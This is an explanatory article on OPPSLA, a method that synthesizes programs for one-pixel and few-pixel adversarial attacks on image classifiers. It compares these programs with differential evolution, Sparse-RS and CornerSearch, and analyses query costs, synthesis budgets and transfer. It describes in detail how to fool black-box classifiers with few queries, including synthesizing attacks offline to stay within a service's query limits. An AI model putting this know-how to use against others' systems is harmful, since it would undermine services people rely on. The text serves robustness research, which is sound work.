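# One-Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs, by Tom Yuviler and Dana Drachsler-Cohen

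## One-pixel attacks, their cost in queries, and program sketches

*One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, by Tom Yuviler and Dana Drachsler-Cohen of the Technion in Haifa, is about making image classifiers fail by changing a single pixel. It appeared in June 2023 as article 187 in volume 7 of the *Proceedings of the ACM on Programming Languages*, as part of PLDI, a leading programming languages conference. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also presented it as a poster at an ICML 2023 workshop on formal verification of machine learning. They claim that a tool called OPPSLA can produce attack programs that match or beat the success rates of earlier attacks while submitting far fewer images to the classifier, often about a tenth as many.

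An image classifier takes a picture, scores each class in a fixed list, such as cat, ship and truck, and answers with the highest-scoring class. Today's classifiers are mostly neural networks, and researchers have known for more than a decade that a small, carefully chosen change to a picture can switch a right answer to a wrong one. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Many attacks add a faint speckle to the whole image, but a one-pixel attack changes a single pixel to any colour and leaves the rest alone. The changed pixel can be easy to spot, but it doesn't stop a person from recognising what the picture shows.

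### What the attacker has to find

The formal version below follows the general definition of an attack that Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen gave in *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness via Synthesis of Repair Programs* (2025). An image x is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers between 0 and 1 for red, green and blue. The classifier is a function N that turns x into a list of scores N(x), one per class, and argmax N(x) is the class with the highest score. Suppose N classifies x correctly, as class y. A one-pixel adversarial example is then an image x′ such that

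- x′ has the same colour as x at every location but one, and
- argmax N(x′) ≠ y.

The attack is untargeted, meaning that any wrong class counts as success, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong class. The first condition limits the L0 distance to 1. This distance counts changes regardless of their size. Here it counts pixels, not colour channels, so changing the red, green and blue values of one pixel is a single change.

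Many attacks on neural networks use the gradient, which measures how fast a score changes as each number in the image changes slightly. This suits attacks that change every pixel a little. It is less useful for a one-pixel attack, which may change its pixel from black to white, far outside the range where the gradient is a decent guide. The attack must also choose a location, and there is no small step from one location to the next. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse-RS*, give some evidence of how much this weakens gradient attacks. They let several attacks change 50 pixels in pictures from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The better of two gradient attacks with full access to a VGG network left it wrong on 87.0% of the pictures, while their own random search, which used no gradients, left it wrong on 98.2%. This evidence is indirect, because changing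 50 pixels is an easier problem than changing one. But the difficulty they point to is the discrete choice of which pixels to change, and a one-pixel attack faces it too.

This line of work usually assumes a score-based black box, where the attacker can submit an image and get back the score of every class, but has no access to the network's weights and so can't compute the gradient. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen call this the more realistic setting, especially for companies that sell access to a model over the internet, where customers can only send inputs and receive outputs. The assumption is still fairly generous to the attacker, because a service that returned only the winning label would give them much less information. Croce and colleagues set that harder case aside.

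So the attacker has to search, and the space is large. The small pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, which gives 1,024 locations. With 256 levels each of red, green and blue, a pixel can take 256³ colours, or about 16.8 million. Call one location together with one new colour a candidate. There are then

1,024 × 16,777,216 ≈ 17.2 billion

candidates for a single small picture. At a thousand queries a second (a query is one submission of an image to the classifier) it would take about 200 days to try them all. An ImageNet picture at the common size of 224 by 224 has 49 times as many locations, and some 840 billion candidates.

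An attacker can stop at the first success, but in the practical case Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen consider, the attacker gets only a few thousand queries, a tiny fraction of the 17 billion possibilities. This limit is plausible. *Pixle* (2022), a paper on another pixel attack, gives the same reason for keeping queries down, which is that many deployed models cap how many a user can make. Charging per query, or watching for thousands of near-identical images from one account, would have a similar effect.

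### Differential evolution

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) made the subject known with *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Their attack uses differential evolution, a general method that optimizes a function without its gradient by keeping a population of trial solutions and recombining them to find better ones. Each trial solution is a candidate written as two coordinates and three colour values. For a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, the procedure runs as follows.

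1. Draw 400 candidates at random, with locations spread evenly over the image and colour values from a bell curve centred on 128, the middle of the scale.
2. Apply each candidate to the original picture, submit the result, and record the probability of the target class.
3. Make 400 children. For each child, pick three members of the population at random and add half the difference between two of them to the third. (The formula as printed in the paper has a plus sign where the standard method has a minus.)
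4. Submit the children. Each one competes with the parent that has the same index, and the better of the two survives.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 up to 100 times, and stop early once the target class passes 50%.

On ImageNet the search drives down the probability of the true class and stops when it falls below 5%.

Every evaluation is a query, so a full run uses about 40,000 queries. Su and colleagues report averages of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations for an adversarial example on their three CIFAR-10 networks, and 25,600 for AlexNet, an older network, on ImageNet. These averages are high partly because the stopping rule requires getting the true class below 5%, which is stricter than getting a wrong answer. An attacker who stopped at the first wrong answer would need fewer queries. Still, the averages are several times the limit for an attacker allowed only a few thousand queries.

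The success rates should be read more carefully than they usually are. Su and colleagues' abstract reports 68.36% on CIFAR-10, which is the mean over three networks. They measured it on a version of the test set from the competition site Kaggle, whose organizers had blurred, rotated, clipped or otherwise altered images in ways they did not publish. The sample included pictures that the networks already misclassified, and Su and colleagues used the networks' own answers in place of the true labels. For each picture they ran nine targeted attacks, one for each other class, and counted the picture as a success if any of the nine worked. If all nine ran to the limit, one picture would take about 360,000 queries.

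They then repeated the test on the original CIFAR-10 images, using only those the networks classified correctly, and the rates fell by half or more.

| Network | Kaggle images, any of nine targets reached | Original images, correctly classified only | Average queries per adversarial example (Kaggle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 68.71% | 22.60% | 16,000 |
| Network in Network | 72.85% | 35.20% | 12,400 |
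| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% | 20,000 |

The middle column comes from a direct untargeted attack, so one might suspect that the nine-attempts rule had inflated the first. It probably isn't the main cause. Su and colleagues also applied the nine-attempts rule to the original images, with a smaller population and fewer rounds, and got 22.67%, 32.00% and 30.33%, nearly the same as the direct attack. The images themselves seem to account for most of the gap. They suggest that the networks are more accurate and more confident on the clean pictures, which makes them harder to fool. (They also altered two of the networks slightly between the tests.)

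If the success rate means the share of correctly classified test images for which an attack finds an adversarial example, then the rates range from 22.6% to 35.2%. That is still high for changing one pixel. But Su and colleagues write, next to two of these figures, that one pixel is enough for most natural images, which the figures don't support. On ImageNet, they attacked AlexNet on 150 images and report a rate of 16.04%.

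Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, surveyed 32 studies from 2017 to 2026 and found that methods built on differential evolution still dominate, though a group of attacks designed for efficiency has also emerged. Differential evolution may not fit the problem well, because step 3 treats a location as a pair of numbers to add and subtract, so combining the locations of several promising pixels may produce a pixel that is not itself promising.

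### Random search

Croce and colleagues posted Sparse-RS in 2020, and their method is simpler. They built it for attacks that may change up to k pixels, and query efficiency was one of their main aims. The quantity it tries to reduce is the margin, the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others:

L(x′) = N_y(x′) − max over r ≠ y of N_r(x′)

When L drops below zero, the classifier is wrong.

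The search starts with k random pixels and gives each a random colour. At each step it swaps some of those pixels for others, colours the new ones at random, and submits the image. It keeps the change only if the margin has shrunk. The search swaps fewer pixels as it goes on, so later steps are refinements. Croce and colleagues stopped at 10,000 queries in the ImageNet tests of untargeted attacks.

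Sparse-RS also restricts its search to the eight corners of the colour cube, where each of red, green and blue is either fully off or fully on: black, white, red, green, blue, yellow, cyan and magenta. The intuition is that if the attacker may change a pixel by any amount, a large change should succeed faster. For one pixel on a CIFAR-10 image, this cuts the number of candidates from 17.2 billion to 8 × 1,024 = 8,192. However, the search will fail on any image that can be misclassified only by using an in-between colour.

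The method needs few queries when it can change many pixels. On ImageNet pictures that a VGG network classified correctly, it succeeded on 97.6% with 50 pixels, using a mean of 737 queries and a median of 88. With 150 pixels, it succeeded on all of them, using a mean of 171 queries.

The main image experiments of Croce and colleagues allow changes to 12 pixels on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 24 on CIFAR-10, and 50 or 150 on ImageNet. Their rule for how many pixels to swap rounds to the nearest positive whole number, so when only one pixel may change, every step replaces it. Each guess then hardly depends on the last. The search still records whether the margin shrank, but it has no partial solution to build on, so it is left guessing among the corner colours, with repeats.

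How well guessing works depends on how many of the 8,192 corner candidates succeed on a given picture. If ten do, the search needs about 820 queries on average. If only one does, the average rises to about 8,200, and 10,000 queries would still miss it roughly three times in ten. A 224 by 224 picture has 401,408 corner candidates, and 10,000 guesses cover at most 2.5% of them. With that many candidates, the order in which an attacker tries them matters a great deal, and random order makes no use of the scores each query returns.

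### Programs with blanks

Differential evolution and Sparse-RS start from scratch on every picture. Even if bright pixels near the centre had fooled a classifier on the last hundred pictures, neither method would try those first on the next one. A person could write a rule for which pixels to try first, but would have to guess which rule suits which classifier. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen instead find the rules with program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program that meets a specification or does well on a stated objective.

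Synthesis has a search problem of its own, because the number of possible programs explodes with their length. Sketching is one way to contain it. Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues introduced the idea in *Programming by Sketching for Bit-Streaming Programs*, at PLDI in 2005, for programs such as ciphers that shuffle long streams of bits. The programmer writes the parts that are easy to get right and leaves blanks for the rest, and a synthesizer fills them in. Here is a toy sketch of a function that should return the larger of two numbers, with `??` as its one blank:

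```
def larger(a, b):
    if ??:
        return a
    return b
```

Suppose the synthesizer may put one of three tests in the blank: `a < b`, `a == b` or `a > b`. It first tries them on the numbers 3 and 5. With `a < b`, the function returns 3, which is wrong, so the synthesizer rejects that test. The other two both give 5. It then tries 5 and 3, for which `a == b` gives 3 and `a > b` gives 5. Only `a > b` is left, and a proof that it works for all pairs of numbers would complete the synthesis. Because the other lines are fixed, the synthesizer has to choose among only three programs instead of all the programs one could write in four lines.

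In the toy example, a filling is either right or wrong. An attack program needs a looser standard, because one way of ordering candidates may be quick on some pictures and slow on others, and no ordering is best on all of them. The synthesizer can instead score each filling by how it performs on a set of training examples and keep the best it finds. In their 2025 paper, Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen call this optimal program synthesis, and contrast it with methods that require a perfect result on every training example and fail when there is none. OPPSLA uses the looser standard. It fills the blanks with conditions, which are true-or-false tests on the picture's pixels and the classifier's scores, and chooses them for a given classifier so that the finished attack needs few queries.

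## How OPPSLA builds an attack program

OPPSLA works in two stages. In the first stage, synthesis, the attacker supplies a classifier and a set of training images, and OPPSLA fills the blanks in the sketch to produce a program. In the second stage, the attacker runs that program, with its conditions now fixed, on a new picture. The program submits candidates until the classifier gives a wrong answer or the queries run out. Synthesis also uses queries, because measuring how many a program needs requires running it against the classifier. OPPSLA therefore suits someone with many pictures to attack much better than someone with one.

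### What a condition can do

The sketch below is an invented example, not OPPSLA's own. It shows how a condition can reduce the number of queries. Its single blank is written `??`.

```
def attack(N, x, y):
    queue = starting_order(candidates(x))
    while queue:
        c = queue.pop(0)
        scores = N(change(x, c))        # one query
        if argmax(scores) != y:
            return change(x, c)         # success
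        if ??:
            move_to_front(neighbours(c), queue)
    return None                         # nothing worked
```

The first line of the body puts the candidates in a queue in a fixed starting order. The loop then takes the first candidate off the queue, applies it to the picture and submits the result to the classifier. If the classifier returns any class other than the true class y, the attack succeeds and ends. Otherwise, the program evaluates the condition in the blank. If the condition is true, the program moves the untried candidates at neighbouring locations to the front of the queue, in the same relative order. The hunch is that a pixel next to one that nearly worked may be worth trying early.

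Now take a made-up picture of eight pixels in a row, and let white be the only new colour, so that there are eight candidates. The starting order is 1, 5, 3, 7, 2, 6, 4, 8, which samples the row coarsely before filling the gaps. In picture A, only changing pixel 6 fools the classifier. In picture B, only changing pixel 3 does. In both, changing pixel 5 lowers the score of the true class by 0.28, and all other failed changes lower it by less than 0.2. Three ways to fill the blank give these query counts:

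| Condition in the blank | Picture A | Picture B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never true | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Always true | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| True-class score fell by more than 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 4.0 |

On picture A, the third program tries pixel 1, then pixel 5, detects the large drop, and tries pixel 6 next. On picture B, the same drop makes it try pixels 6 and 4 first, which wastes two queries. It still has the best average query count, so a synthesizer that scored programs by that average would choose it.

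The condition can change the order of the queue but can't remove anything from it, so all three programs try all eight candidates before giving up. With enough queries, they therefore succeed on exactly the same pictures. With a limit of five queries per picture, however, the third program fools the classifier on both pictures, while the other two fool it only on B. So even conditions that only reorder the queue can raise the success rate when queries are limited.

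The conditions don't help on a picture that has no one-pixel adversarial example, because the program goes through the whole queue or hits the limit whatever the conditions are. A different sketch could let a condition discard candidates. This would save queries on such pictures, but it might also discard the only pixel that works. The synthesizer would then have to weigh the queries saved against the successful attacks lost.

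### A shorter list of candidates

The full queue of candidates for a CIFAR-10 picture has 17.2 billion entries, too many for an attack to work through. CornerSearch, the attack Croce and Hein introduced in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), had already cut this to 8,192 by using only the eight corner colours, as Sparse-RS does.

CornerSearch tries every corner colour at every location, without prioritising any, and stops if the classifier gives a wrong answer. If it never does, no corner colour at any location will fool the classifier on that picture. Another one-pixel attack limited to corner colours can therefore match CornerSearch's success rate with fewer queries, but can't exceed it.

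Croce and Hein point out that the classifier can process the altered pictures in large batches, which makes their attack much faster than an evolutionary one. They weren't trying to save queries in this step. Batching helps a researcher who has the classifier on their own machine, but an attacker with a few thousand queries would run out before the end of the list. If exactly one of the 8,192 candidates works, going through the list in random order without repeats takes about 4,100 queries on average. A program that reliably put the right candidate in the first tenth of the list would never need more than 820.

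### Typed conditions

OPPSLA builds its conditions from typed expressions. A type says what kind of thing an expression stands for, and the synthesizer combines only expressions whose types fit. A small invented grammar shows the idea:

```
Condition ::= Colour > c | Colour < c
            | Drop > s   | Drop < s
            | Dist > d   | Dist < d
Colour    ::= red(p) | green(p) | blue(p) | brightness(p)
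Drop      ::= score_before(y) - score_after(y)
Dist      ::= distance_from_centre(p)
```

Here p is the pixel the program has just tried, with its original colour, and c, s and d are constants, each from a range that suits its type. Possible conditions include `Drop > 0.2`, from the example above, and `brightness(p) > 0.8`, which is true if the pixel was bright before the attack changed it. The grammar doesn't allow a condition that compares a pixel's brightness with its distance from the centre. Such a comparison would run, since both are numbers, but it would be a strange reason to try one pixel before another.

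A program can use the colours of the original picture before it makes any queries. Getting the classifier's scores takes a query each time, but they give information about this particular picture and classifier.

*Neural Sketch Learning for Conditional Program Generation* (2017) gives two reasons why random search can complete a sketch in practice, even though the worst case grows exponentially with program length. The search doesn't have to discover the program's overall structure, and the types of arguments and return values rule out many ways to fill in the sketch. The paper is about programs made of method calls, but both reasons also apply to conditions in an attack.

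Even this small grammar produces too many programs to test them all, so the synthesizer has to sample. The grammar has six quantities and two directions of comparison. With 100 possible constants for each combination, that makes 1,200 conditions. A sketch with three blanks for conditions would have 1,200³ fillings, about 1.7 billion. If testing one program took 100 training images at 200 queries each, testing them all would take about 35 trillion queries, or about 110 years at 10,000 queries a second.

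### The search for good conditions

OPPSLA searches for attack programs using a method inspired by the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to draw samples from a complicated probability distribution.

1. Fill the blanks with random conditions, run the program on the training images, and record its average number of queries.
2. Make a small random change, such as a new constant, a reversed comparison or a different quantity in one condition.
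3. Run the changed program on the same images.
4. If the average has gone down, keep the change. If it has gone up, keep the change anyway with some probability, which shrinks as the increase grows.
5. Go back to step 2, and at the end return the best program found along the way.

Step 4 needs a formula. For illustration, let q(P) be the average number of queries that program P needs, and give it the score

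S(P) = exp(−0.01 × q(P)),

so that fewer queries mean a higher score. The search moves from P to the changed program P′ with probability

min(1, S(P′) / S(P)) = min(1, exp(−0.01 × (q(P′) − q(P)))).

Suppose the current program averages 200 queries (the numbers here are invented). OPPSLA always keeps a change that lowers the average to 180. It keeps a change that raises the average to 220 with probability exp(−0.2), or about 0.82, and one that raises it to 500 with probability exp(−3), or about 0.05.

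The search accepts some worse programs because the parts of a program's conditions interact. A new quantity in one condition may be useless until its constant also changes, and a search that rejected every worse program would never reach the second change. The factor 0.01 controls how readily the search accepts worse programs. With a factor of 0.1, it would accept the move from 200 to 220 with probability 0.14 and behave much more like plain hill climbing. With 0.001, it would accept even the jump to 500 about three times in four and move mostly at random.

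The full Metropolis-Hastings rule also corrects for changes that are easier to make in one direction than in the other. With this correction, the search visits each program in proportion to its score over the long run. Sampling requires that property, but a synthesizer only has to find one good program, so a method that is only "inspired by" the original loses little by leaving the correction out.

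The average query count over training images is a rough measure, though, because the counts vary so much between images. If a change to the program adds 8,000 queries on one image out of 100 and makes no difference on the rest, the average rises by 80 and the chance of keeping the change falls to 0.45. A single hard-to-attack image can therefore influence which changes the search keeps, at least when the training set is small.

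If the score left out failed attacks, a program could improve its average by running into the query limit on every hard picture. Without a limit, programs whose conditions only reorder the candidates all fail on the same pictures, so none could gain this way. With a limit, the score has to include a penalty for each failure, and the size of that penalty affects which program scores best.

OPPSLA can search over whole programs because the blanks are few and small. When Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen later worked on repairing networks, they judged that sampling full programs would take far too many samples, so they built a different kind of search.

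### From one pixel to a few

For many images, changing one pixel is not enough to cause a misclassification. *One-Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* extends OPPSLA to few-pixel attacks and aims to change as few pixels as possible. In the usual Sparse-RS setting, the attacker instead fixes the number of pixels in advance and may use all of them.

With corner colours only, a CIFAR-10 picture has 8,192 ways to change one pixel, about 33.5 million ways to change two, and 91 billion ways to change three. For two or more pixels, the full list is too long for any ordering to be much use, so the attack has to build larger changes from what it learned from smaller ones.

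CornerSearch is a worked-out example of how to do this. When all its one-pixel changes have failed, it already has the classifier's scores for each of them. It ranks the changes by the margin they left, the same quantity that Sparse-RS tries to reduce, so those that came closest to success are at the top. Then it draws k changes from the best N and applies them together. The change at rank i comes up with probability

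(2N − 2i + 1) / N².

With N = 100, each draw has a 1.99% chance of picking the top-ranked change and a 0.01% chance of picking the last-ranked one. CornerSearch also ranks changes separately for each wrong class, so it can combine pixels that all push the picture towards the same class, such as "truck". It starts with pairs of pixels and adds another pixel each time a set number of attempts all fail.

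Croce and Hein chose to draw pixels afresh each time rather than keep the best single change, search for the best second pixel to go with it, and so on. That more obvious method would need another pass over the candidates in each round, and a poor first choice would stay in the picture for good. Their own method still needs a full first pass of 8,192 queries before it tries any pair. A program that found promising pixels early could save a good part of those queries.

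### How much to leave blank

The designers of a sketch also have to decide how much of the attack to write themselves. *Automated Decision-based Adversarial Attacks* (Fu, Dong and colleagues, 2021) leaves far more of the attack unspecified than OPPSLA does. Its system, AutoDA, searches for attacks in a harder setting, where the classifier returns only its winning label. AutoDA measures changes by the L2 distance, the straight-line distance between two images, so an attack may alter every pixel a little.

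AutoDA aims to discover attack algorithms automatically, but it still uses a sketch. Fu and colleagues took the main loop from an earlier human-designed attack. The loop begins with a picture so noisy that the classifier already gets it wrong. At each step, a function called `generate()` proposes a new picture, and the loop accepts it if the classifier is still wrong and the picture is closer to the original. The loop and the rule for adjusting the step size are fixed, and AutoDA searches only for the body of `generate()`.

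That still leaves a very large number of possible programs. AutoDA writes the function line by line from ten operations on numbers and vectors, such as addition, division and the dot product, with no loops or branches. Most such programs are useless, and much of the system is designed to avoid wasting time on them. It starts each program with three lines that are likely to be useful, which compute the difference between the original picture and the current one, the length of that difference and its direction. It discards programs that don't use all their inputs. It runs the rest on ten test inputs and discards any that produce a picture no closer to the original than the current one. It then uses the remaining programs to attack a small network, trained to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, that can process more than 60,000 pictures a second on one graphics card.

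By contrast, every filling of the toy sketch above is a complete attack that will find an adversarial example if its list contains one. A bad choice by the synthesizer can only make the attack slower. This is probably the main advantage of a tight sketch, and it also suits a search by small changes. Moving a threshold from 0.20 to 0.21 will usually have a small effect on the number of queries, so programs similar to a good one tend to be good too. In a sequence of vector operations, replacing one addition with a division is likely to ruin the program. AutoDA generates its programs at random and doesn't try to improve them by mutation. Fu and colleagues give practical reasons for this, mainly that random search is simple and easy to spread over many machines.

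A tight sketch keeps the search from discovering unexpected kinds of attack. The attacks that AutoDA found match or beat the best human-designed attacks of their kind, and they share sequences of operations with some of them. Fu and colleagues take this as evidence that some of the human heuristics were sound. OPPSLA can't produce similar evidence about its own sketch, because its designers wrote the sketch by hand. If they left out a useful quantity or a useful way to respond to a failed query, the search can't add it. However, OPPSLA fits its conditions to the classifier under attack, whereas AutoDA searches on small stand-in networks and then runs the resulting algorithms on larger ones.

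Morshed and colleagues name overfitting to the predefined conditions as a risk of OPPSLA. This description combines two problems. The first is that the grammar may be too narrow to express the best attack on some classifier, which is close to the opposite of overfitting. The second is that the search may overfit by picking a threshold that happens to suit the training images, so that the program needs more queries on new ones. More training images would reduce the second problem, but fixing the first would require a richer grammar, which would give the search more ways to overfit.

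## Queries, success rates and transfer in the experiments

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested OPPSLA in 2023 on several deep networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They found that the synthesized programs also work on other classifiers. The main claim in *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* is that OPPSLA "often" needs roughly a tenth as many queries as rival attacks, so the saving isn't that large against every rival on every network. The abstract of their ICML workshop poster omits "often", but the journal wording is more careful and is the better one to rely on. The claim covers only attacks that existed in 2023.

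Morshed and colleagues give a smaller number in their 2026 review. They write that OPPSLA needed three times fewer queries than differential evolution, but in a comparison table they call it three times faster than "baselines", which is a different claim. Neither fits well with a tenfold saving, especially since differential evolution needs so many queries. The review also cites OPPSLA under three different reference numbers, one of which it uses elsewhere for a denoising defence. The threefold figure may describe a single comparison or belong to another paper. The journal claim is safer to quote.

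### What an average counts

A failed attack has no natural query count, so the average can either leave failures out or count each one at the query limit. This choice makes a large difference for one-pixel attacks because they fail so often.

If an attack succeeds on a share p of the pictures and uses all L allowed queries on the rest, it averages at least (1 − p) × L queries over all pictures. No rival with the same limit can average more than L, so a tenfold advantage requires p to be at least 0.9. Su and colleagues fooled their three CIFAR-10 networks on 22.6% to 35.2% of correctly classified pictures. At a success rate of 35%, the largest possible advantage is 1/0.65, or about 1.5. The claimed tenfold saving therefore most likely refers only to successful attacks.

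That is a reasonable measure, but it can rank two attacks, A and B, in the wrong order. In this invented example, each attack gets 100 pictures and 10,000 queries per picture, and A succeeds on every picture that B does, plus ten more.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures fooled | 40 | 30 |
| Mean queries, successes only | 300 | 150 |
| Mean queries, each failure counted as 10,000 | 6,120 | 7,045 |
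| Mean queries on the 30 pictures both fool | 120 | 150 |

A is faster than B on the pictures they both fool. Its average in the second row is twice B's only because it also succeeds on ten hard pictures, at 840 queries each. An attack that stopped early on every difficult picture would have an even lower average than B. The last row is probably the fairest comparison of speed, as long as the success rates appear next to it.

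The choice between mean and median can matter as much. When Croce and colleagues let Sparse-RS change 150 pixels on a VGG network, it needed a mean of 171 queries but a median of only 25, because a few long runs raised the mean. Comparing one attack's median with another's mean could therefore make one of two identical attacks seem to need about seven times as many queries as the other. Croce and colleagues also plot the success rate against the number of queries. This avoids most of these problems, because a reader can pick any query limit and see which attack has fooled more pictures by then.

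### How much the conditions contribute

A tenfold reduction in queries compared with other attacks would not prove that program synthesis caused it. The sketch also includes choices its designers made by hand, such as which colours to try and where to start, and these could account for much of the reduction.

Running the same sketch with every condition set to false, and again with random conditions, would separate the effect of the handwritten sketch from that of the synthesized conditions. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a rival attack needs 1,000 queries, the sketch without conditions needs 250, and the synthesized program needs 100. The handwritten part then reduces queries by a factor of 4 and the conditions by a further factor of 2.5, for a tenfold reduction in total. If random conditions also needed about 100 queries, the search for good conditions would have added nothing.

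Few-pixel attacks need to be compared on the number of pixels they change as well as on queries, because an attack can save queries by changing more pixels. On ImageNet, Sparse-RS needed less than a quarter as many queries with 150 pixels as with 50. OPPSLA's few-pixel extension tries to change as few pixels as possible, so a comparison on queries alone would favour Sparse-RS whenever it was allowed to change many pixels. To pursue the same goal with Sparse-RS, an attacker could run it with one pixel, then two, then three. At 10,000 queries per run, a picture that needs three pixels would use 20,000 queries before the third run began.

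### Paying for synthesis

Query counts for a finished program leave out the queries used to synthesize it. If synthesis takes T queries and the program then saves s queries per image, the savings make up for the synthesis queries after T/s images.

For an invented case, let the search test 500 programs on 100 training images at an average of 200 queries each. Then

T = 500 × 100 × 200 = 10,000,000.

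If the program needs 200 queries on a new picture and another attack needs 2,000, then s = 1,800 and the program makes up for the queries used to synthesize it after about 5,600 pictures. But this assumes that every picture has a one-pixel adversarial example. If only a third do, and the program saves no queries on the others, the average saving falls to 600 and the number of pictures required rises to about 16,700, more than the 10,000 in the CIFAR-10 test set.

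Training images with no successful candidate also increase the number of queries synthesis needs. If the program tries all 8,192 corner candidates before stopping, one such image takes as many queries as 41 ordinary ones each time the search tests a new program. The attacker can avoid repeating these queries by dropping the image after its first failure. This is safe when the conditions only reorder the candidates, because no other program would have succeeded on that image.

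The query limit is a more serious difficulty than the break-even point. The case for OPPSLA is based on an attacker who gets only a few thousand queries. The ten million queries that synthesis takes in this example are 2,000 times a limit of 5,000, so this attacker couldn't synthesize the program against the target. A separate limit for each image wouldn't help, because the search submits variants of each training image 100,000 times. Someone testing their own network has no such limit and needs only computing time for synthesis, but an outside attacker needs some way to do the synthesis elsewhere.

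### Using a program on another classifier

With program transfer, the attacker synthesizes a program against a classifier they control, where queries are almost free, and then runs it against the target. The target never receives the ten million queries used for synthesis, so if the program still reduces queries there, the attacker saves queries from the first image. One program can also be used against several targets.

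Researchers more often use "transfer" for adversarial images, where the attacker finds an altered picture that fools one network and submits the same picture to another. This takes one query and no scores, but the attack fails if the second network classifies the picture correctly. When a program is transferred, only its rules for choosing what to try next carry over. It runs a new search on the second network, submitting candidates and reading that network's scores, and may end up changing a different pixel.

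Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen contrast their programs with existing one-pixel attacks, which run from scratch on every classifier and input. The contrast is fair, but transfer must preserve the saving in queries. Running on a second network is not enough, because differential evolution also runs on any classifier without modification. Eventually finding an adversarial example is not enough either, if the conditions only reorder a fixed list. The most informative comparison is between the transferred program, a program synthesized for the new network, and the sketch with no conditions. If the transferred program needs about as many queries as the newly synthesized one, the conditions describe something that the two networks share. If it needs at least as many as the sketch with no conditions, the saving comes from the handwritten sketch.

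Some conditions should transfer better than others. A hypothetical condition could check whether the true class's score fell by more than 0.2. On a network that gives the true class a probability above 0.99 for nearly every picture, failed changes may hardly ever lower the score that much. The condition would then almost never be true, and the program would fall back on its starting order. A condition on the original pixel's brightness doesn't depend on the network's confidence, but it helps only if both networks are sensitive to the same kinds of pixels.

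Morshed and colleagues mention transfer from VGG-16 to ResNet18. Both are convolutional networks, which build up their answer from small neighbouring patches of the picture, so this is a fairly easy test. Transfer to a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and relates them all to one another, would be harder.

### Training images, scores and larger pictures

Transfer removes the need to synthesize on the target classifier, but the attacker still needs training images. These are public for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To attack a company's private classifier of factory defects, for example, the attacker would have to collect pictures similar to the ones it handles and know their correct classes. Conditions that fit a narrow set of training images could also work poorly on other pictures. Measuring queries on images the synthesizer never used reveals ordinary overfitting, but if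 those images come from the same collection as the training images, it gives little evidence of how well the conditions work on pictures from elsewhere.

OPPSLA also needs the classifier's scores, an assumption that Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen defend as realistic for online services. If a service returned only the winning label, the attack program would be weaker but could still work. It could detect a success from the label and use conditions on the picture's colours, but it would lose the conditions that depend on how much a failed attempt lowered the score. Rounding the scores would weaken it less, because only small drops would be hidden.

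Larger pictures are harder for every attack of this type. For an ImageNet picture, the full list of candidates in Croce and Hein's CornerSearch is 40 times as long as the query limit that Croce and colleagues set for the other black-box attacks in their comparison, so they gave CornerSearch 600,000 queries. A longer list makes a good order more valuable to OPPSLA but also harder to achieve. With 2,000 queries, the program would have to put a successful candidate in the first 0.5% of a list that long, whereas the first quarter would be enough for a CIFAR-10 picture. A success rate on CIFAR-10 therefore can't substitute for one on ImageNet.

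Morshed and colleagues found that nearly all the evidence on one-pixel attacks comes from older, convolutional networks such as VGG and ResNet, and that virtually no eligible study gives standardized measurements on vision transformers or on the image encoders of multimodal models. They warn against taking this gap as a sign that newer networks are safer or weaker, which seems right. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen tested a defence on two transformers, DeiT and ViT, in 2025, but those experiments don't show how many queries an OPPSLA program would need on those networks.

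### Later attacks

Researchers have continued to develop sparse attacks since 2023, mostly ones that change more than one pixel. In *BruSLeAttack* (2024), Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe introduced a score-based attack that takes a fixed pixel budget and searches for the pixels to change and their new colours. It has a much higher success rate than Sparse-RS across query budgets of up to 10,000. They tested it on transformers as well as convolutional networks. This is good evidence that Sparse-RS could be improved, but it doesn't show that BruSLeAttack would beat OPPSLA at changing one pixel, where there is no combination of pixels to improve step by step.

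Unlike OPPSLA, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) assumes that the attacker can compute the network's gradient. Its random search uses the gradient to propose changes and keeps them according to their effect on the loss. It matched or beat the best of three other attacks, two that use gradients and Sparse-RS, in 17 of 18 main settings. An attacker who can only submit pictures can't compute a gradient, so the method doesn't replace OPPSLA. It is more useful to someone who owns the network and wants to know how weak it is. The use of Sparse-RS as the only black-box attack in the comparison also shows that this 2020 method is still a standard baseline.

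| Attack | Pixels changed | What the attacker sees | What carries over to the next picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPPSLA | One, or as few as possible | Scores | The synthesized conditions |
| Sparse-RS | Up to a fixed number | Scores | Nothing |
| BruSLeAttack | Up to a fixed number | Scores | Nothing learned from earlier pictures |
| Gradient-guided random search | Up to a fixed number | Scores and gradients | Nothing learned from earlier pictures |

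Newer one-pixel and few-pixel attacks are no easier to rank. Of those Morshed and colleagues list, RISOPA runs 57 times faster than differential evolution but needs partial access to the model. CriPI reaches an 83% success rate on CIFAR-10 with five pixels. OPA4HR, designed for high-resolution pictures, cuts the number of queries by about half. These figures measure different things against different baselines, and Morshed and colleagues caution that even success rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies use different datasets, networks and rules. They call for tests on the same images and networks under one protocol, which would be easier if more researchers published their code. Morshed and colleagues rate 28 of the 32 studies they review as reproducible, but count only two with full code repositories.

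## From synthesizing attacks to repairing and verifying networks

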